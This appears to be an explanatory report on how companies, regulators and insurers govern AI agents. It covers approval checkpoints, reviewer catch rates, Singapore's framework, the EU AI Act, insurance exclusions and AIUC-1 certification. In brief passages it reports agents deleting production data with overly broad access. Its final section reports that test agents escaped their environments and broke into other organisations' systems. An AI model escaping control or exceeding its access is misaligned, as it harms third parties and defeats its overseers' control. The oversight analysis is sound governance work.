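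The Avanade question was about authorising AI initiatives, not approving each action an agent takes. A manager can want a new refund agent approved in a week instead of three months and still want a person to approve every refund above $500. Demand for faster sign-off is therefore compatible with the fall Plumb reported in the share of companies allowing or planning unreviewed production changes.

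How a company speeds up its reviews also matters. The equipment firm could run a ready-made set of staged refund requests on any new agent in an afternoon, or it could reach a decision just as quickly by skipping the tests. Either would satisfy the 87% who want faster authorisation, but the firm would learn whether the agent pays impostors only if it ran the tests.

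## What regulators and insurers ask for

A regulator or an insurer could require the equipment firm to run those tests. In 2026, official bodies in Singapore, the European Union and the United States published guidance or changed rules that affect AI agents. None seems to have said how low an agent's failure rate must be before a company stops approving its actions. The closest thing to an outside standard of evidence is a private certificate, which vendors buy partly to get insurance.

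### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's government launched guidance on AI agents in January 2026, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. IMDA published version 1.5, the current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on May 20 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5.

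Before a company deploys an agent, IMDA wants it to assess how likely the agent is to go wrong and how much harm it could do, including whether its actions are reversible. The company should then limit the agent's tools and test whether it completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. A gradual rollout can stage autonomy by giving the agent more authority over time, but it can also just give the same agent to more users.

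The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Although the guidance comes from a government, the company judges the evidence, as it does in the vendors' schemes.

IMDA recommends human approval at significant points in an agent's work. Its examples include final decisions in healthcare or law, unusual behaviour, and irreversible actions such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages. IMDA says only that checkpoints "can include" such actions, so an employee need not approve every reply from a customer service agent. Requiring that would leave little reason to use the agent. IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the equipment firm could keep its $500 limit. A customer using AWS's scheme would have good reason to add a similar approval step for its most trusted agents.

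In the January version, IMDA warned that reviewers may develop alert fatigue and trust automation too much. It suggested training them to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. Version 1.5 adds monitoring of how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. It also suggests that reviewers justify decisions on high-risk actions in writing.

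Response times can reveal the worst reviewing. An employee who approves 200 refunds in 40 minutes has spent an average of 12 seconds on each. Override rates, like MightyBot's, are harder to interpret unless the company deliberately adds some bad refunds to the queue.

IMDA's advice on permissions would have helped in some of the earlier cases. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, a preference the PocketOS deletion would support. It also says users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That rule would not have stopped Kiro at Amazon, because the engineer's own role was already too broad, but IMDA's separate advice to give each agent only the access its task needs would have stopped it.

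One of the framework's case studies shows how MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, applies such advice. MSD sorts its agents into five levels. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing "where appropriate". MSD is also building a system to enforce its policies while agents run and, sensibly, will not enable the higher levels until it is in place. But the case study only lists the reviews an agent must go through, not the results it must achieve.

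According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following the framework might make it easier for a company to show a court that it had taken reasonable care, but would not automatically protect it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

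Article 14 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. For most business software, the classification depends on the system's purpose. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the high-risk areas. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness also count, as the leasing industry group Leaseurope points out.

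Most of the agents in the earlier cases would fall outside these areas. A coding agent such as Claude Code is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database, and neither is an agent that pays refunds. If the equipment firm used an agent to rank job applicants, Article 14 would apply. It would probably also apply if the agent assessed whether an individual restaurant owner could buy ovens on credit, but not if the buyer was a limited company.

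An agent's autonomy therefore doesn't determine whether the article applies. A tool that ranks applicants for a manager to consider can be high-risk, while an agent that sends $20,000 refunds without supervision is not. This makes sense for a law mainly meant to protect people's safety and rights, but it leaves many expensive mistakes to other laws.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a covered system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

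The law does not set a minimum catch rate. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documents that authorities can inspect. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* notes that the high-risk rules also cover risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting. A provider might argue that an approval button, a stop button and some training are enough, and an authority could reply that people who catch 15% of dangerous actions do not provide effective oversight. The obvious way to settle this would be to test the reviewers, but it is unclear whether authorities will demand such tests.

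Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed the duties for these listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the new date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2028.

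Companies that deploy early may avoid the duties for longer. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt, with limited exceptions, until its design changes significantly. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore qualify for the exemption. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last, but a vendor could argue that a new model or an extra tool is only a minor update. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificate would avoid this argument because any change of model or tools would end the certificate.

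### Security agencies and bank regulators

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners were more cautious about agents than IMDA. CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on May 1. The partners were the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

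The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). In a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish, the agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

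Many companies already go further than this, including those in EY's December survey that let agents start financial transactions or sign contracts. However, Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* explains that the agencies were mainly addressing high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, so a shop that lets an agent refund $20 is not necessarily ignoring their advice.

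The passage on unexpected behaviour applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards "mature". This is a kind of evidence threshold for the whole industry, but the passage doesn't define maturity. A vendor with a new testing method could claim that the threshold had been met, and a cautious security manager could always disagree.

US regulators' guidance to banks on managing the risks of models does not cover generative AI or agents, even though banks might seem the companies most likely to face strict requirements. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026, excludes these technologies because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It replaced guidance from 2011 on models such as formulas that predict whether borrowers will repay. The new version keeps independent validation, in which people who did not build a model check it,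 as *Control 2.6*, part of an online compliance guide for financial firms, explains.

Kovrr's *Building a Defensible AI Governance Framework for Regulated Industries* (2026) points out that banks must still govern agents through their existing risk management. Kovrr sells risk-measurement tools and benefits if banks feel they need help, but the gap it describes is real. The guidance calls for independent checks on the formula that recommends a loan, but not on an agent that could pay the loan out. Independent validation is also the bank practice that vendors most need to copy in their staged schemes.

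| Source | Latest date | Binding on companies? | Who judges whether an agent is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | June 5, 2026 | No | The company |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to listed uses from December 2, 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Usually the provider, subject to inspection |
| Joint guidance from six security agencies | May 1, 2026 | No | The organisation |
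| US guidance on bank models | April 17, 2026 | Leaves agents out | The bank, subject to supervision |

### How an exclusion changes the value of a gate

Insurers could set safety standards for agents where regulators have not, because they can charge more for a dangerous agent or refuse to cover it. But *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about insuring agents, notes that existing policies generally don't mention AI risks. Many companies may therefore learn only after a loss whether their insurer considers an agent's mistake an ordinary error and covers it.

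An AI exclusion in an insurance policy removes doubt about coverage by leaving the loss with the company. Insure Your Agent, a website that promotes agent insurance, says that insurers are adding these exclusions at renewal. The site has an interest in worrying its readers, so its claim is thin evidence of how common exclusions are.

In the refund example, one refund in 2,000 goes to an impostor, at a loss of $20,000. An attentive reviewer catches 80% of these, and each review costs $2. Suppose the equipment firm's insurance policy has a $1,000 deductible, so the firm pays the first $1,000 of each loss and the insurer pays the rest.

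| Insurance | What review saves the firm per refund | Net of the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy excludes AI losses | $8.00 | +$6.00 |
| Policy covers them, same premium with or without review | $0.40 | −$1.60 |
| Policy covers them, premium reflects expected claims | $8.00 | +$6.00 |

The exclusion gives the firm a strong reason to keep its reviewer. A policy with a fixed premium protects the firm much better, but gives it no financial reason to keep the reviewer. The insurer would then pay for more refunds to impostors, and would presumably raise everyone's premiums eventually. An exclusion can also hurt outsiders, because a small firm without cover may be unable to compensate the people its agent harms.

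To keep human review of refunds worthwhile, the insurer has to charge more when nobody reviews them. The premium should differ by $7.60 per refund, or $76,000 for every 10,000 refunds. But a reviewer who catches only 15% of bad refunds saves the insurer about $1.40 per refund, so the discount should be much smaller. An insurer that asks only whether a person approves payments would charge the same price in both cases. It also needs to know the catch rate, which most companies have never measured.

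### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to supply some of this information. Fortune (2025) reported at the company's launch in July 2025 that it would combine audits, liability insurance and a standard for agents, and would price the insurance according to how safe a system is. Rune Kvist, a co-founder, compared the idea to crash tests run by independent bodies rather than by the carmaker.

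The standard, AIUC-1, has 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes three steps to certification. First, AIUC helps the vendor fix any gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then attacks the system to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, follows planted instructions or misuses its tools. Finally, an auditor of the vendor's choice reviews the evidence. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends AIUC to job seekers, the certificate lasts a year and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

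Quarterly tests are much better than a single test before release, but a vendor could change an agent's model the day after a quarterly test. Unless the change prompted another test, customers could rely on an untested version for nearly three months.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs says it had 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC divided them evenly. Under the rule of three, passing every test in a category would mean that fewer than about 0.7% of similar attempts would succeed. Like AWS's honeypots, such targeted tests are stronger evidence than 50 ordinary actions. But certificates are pass or fail,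 so a buyer can't learn from one how many tests were failed.

The tests also can't cover every agent customers build. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million, over 500 for each test. The certificate may be good evidence that the platform resists common attacks, but the equipment firm could still give its own voice agent the wrong returns policy or too much access to the payment system.

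AIUC works with traditional insurers to design the policies. According to TBPN Digest, a vendor names the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for those. Why You Should Join lists invented facts, leaked data, harmful content, intellectual property disputes and faulty tool actions among the failures AIUC can insure. The equipment firm should find out which risks its vendor chose, because a policy that covers leaks and false answers might pay nothing for a mistaken refund.

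There seem to be no public figures for how much of this cover insurers have sold, and no published scale of premiums. AIUC's prices are supposed to depend on its audit, which can give credit for safeguards such as better control over tools. It is not public whether a vendor pays more when its agents can act without approval. Such a vendor should pay more, because an agent that pays refunds can cause much larger losses than one that only drafts them, even if both do equally well in the same tests.

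AIUC is less independent than the crash-test comparison suggests. It writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because they depend on vendors for repeat business. The risk of paying claims gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but how strong a reason depends on how much of each claim it pays itself rather than leaving to the insurers it works with.

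AIUC also promotes its services as a way to speed up deployment. Kvist argues that risk managers at large companies often have to approve or reject an agent without enough data, and that insurance removes this bottleneck. The full title of the Cognitive Revolution interview contains the phrase "Accelerate AI Adoption", and its supporters include Intercom, the company behind Fin. The certificate still deserves consideration, because a test can speed up a decision by providing useful evidence, and AIUC at least sometimes has money at stake if that evidence is wrong.

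### Requiring a gate or requiring proof

Companies can reasonably object to laws that would require human approval, because reviewers may click through the prompts, as most of Anthropic's testers did. If a law made the equipment firm review 10,000 refunds and the reviewer caught 15% of the bad ones, the firm would spend $20,000 to prevent $15,000 of losses, including customers' losses, so the law would do more harm than good. A reviewer who caught 80% would prevent $80,000 of losses.

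The catch rate determines whether the gate is worth having, so a regulator could instead require proof of that rate. The equipment firm could add 100 fake refund requests from impostors to the queue and block payment on any the reviewer approved. If the reviewer caught 80 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. The extra reviews would cost $200, about 1% of the cost of reviewing 10,000 refunds, and the firm would also have to prepare convincing fakes.

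Such a rule can treat human and automatic checks equally. If an automatic check caught more of the same fakes without blocking too many real refunds, the firm could use it instead of a human one. A law that required a person's approval would prevent this.

The firm should not choose the fakes itself, because it could make them easy to spot. An outside tester would solve that problem but would cost more, especially per refund for small firms. If the test cost $10,000, a retailer with a million refunds would pay a cent for each, while a firm with 10,000 would pay a dollar, half the cost of the review. It would be reasonable to require outside testing only above a certain potential loss, such as for unreviewed payments of more than $5,000, and to let firms test themselves below it.

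Outside testers also know less about the business. They might send the equipment firm crude scams and miss that real impostors usually pose as restaurants that have just changed owners. It may work best if the firm's fraud staff suggest the cases and the outsider selects and scores them. That would still be stricter than any of the official guidance on agents.

### Liability after the test escapes of 2026

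Without requirements from regulators or insurers, a company may first have to defend its evidence in court, after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI's poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also accuses the company of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and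 published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The case relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a rule specific to agents. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of money that others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its agents could cost the company far more.

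The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its October questions. It sent those questions because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers incidents during tests.

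Neither case concerns a business that bought an agent and gave it too much authority, but such businesses may learn most from California's argument about foreseeability. If earlier escapes should have warned OpenAI, a company whose refund agent has already paid one impostor will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen a second payment. Almost every organisation in EY's survey has had some kind of problem or near miss.

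The same argument could discourage companies from keeping records. A log of near misses helps a company decide when an agent is ready for more authority, but a plaintiff could also use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. Courts could encourage companies to keep logs anyway by treating missing records as evidence of carelessness.
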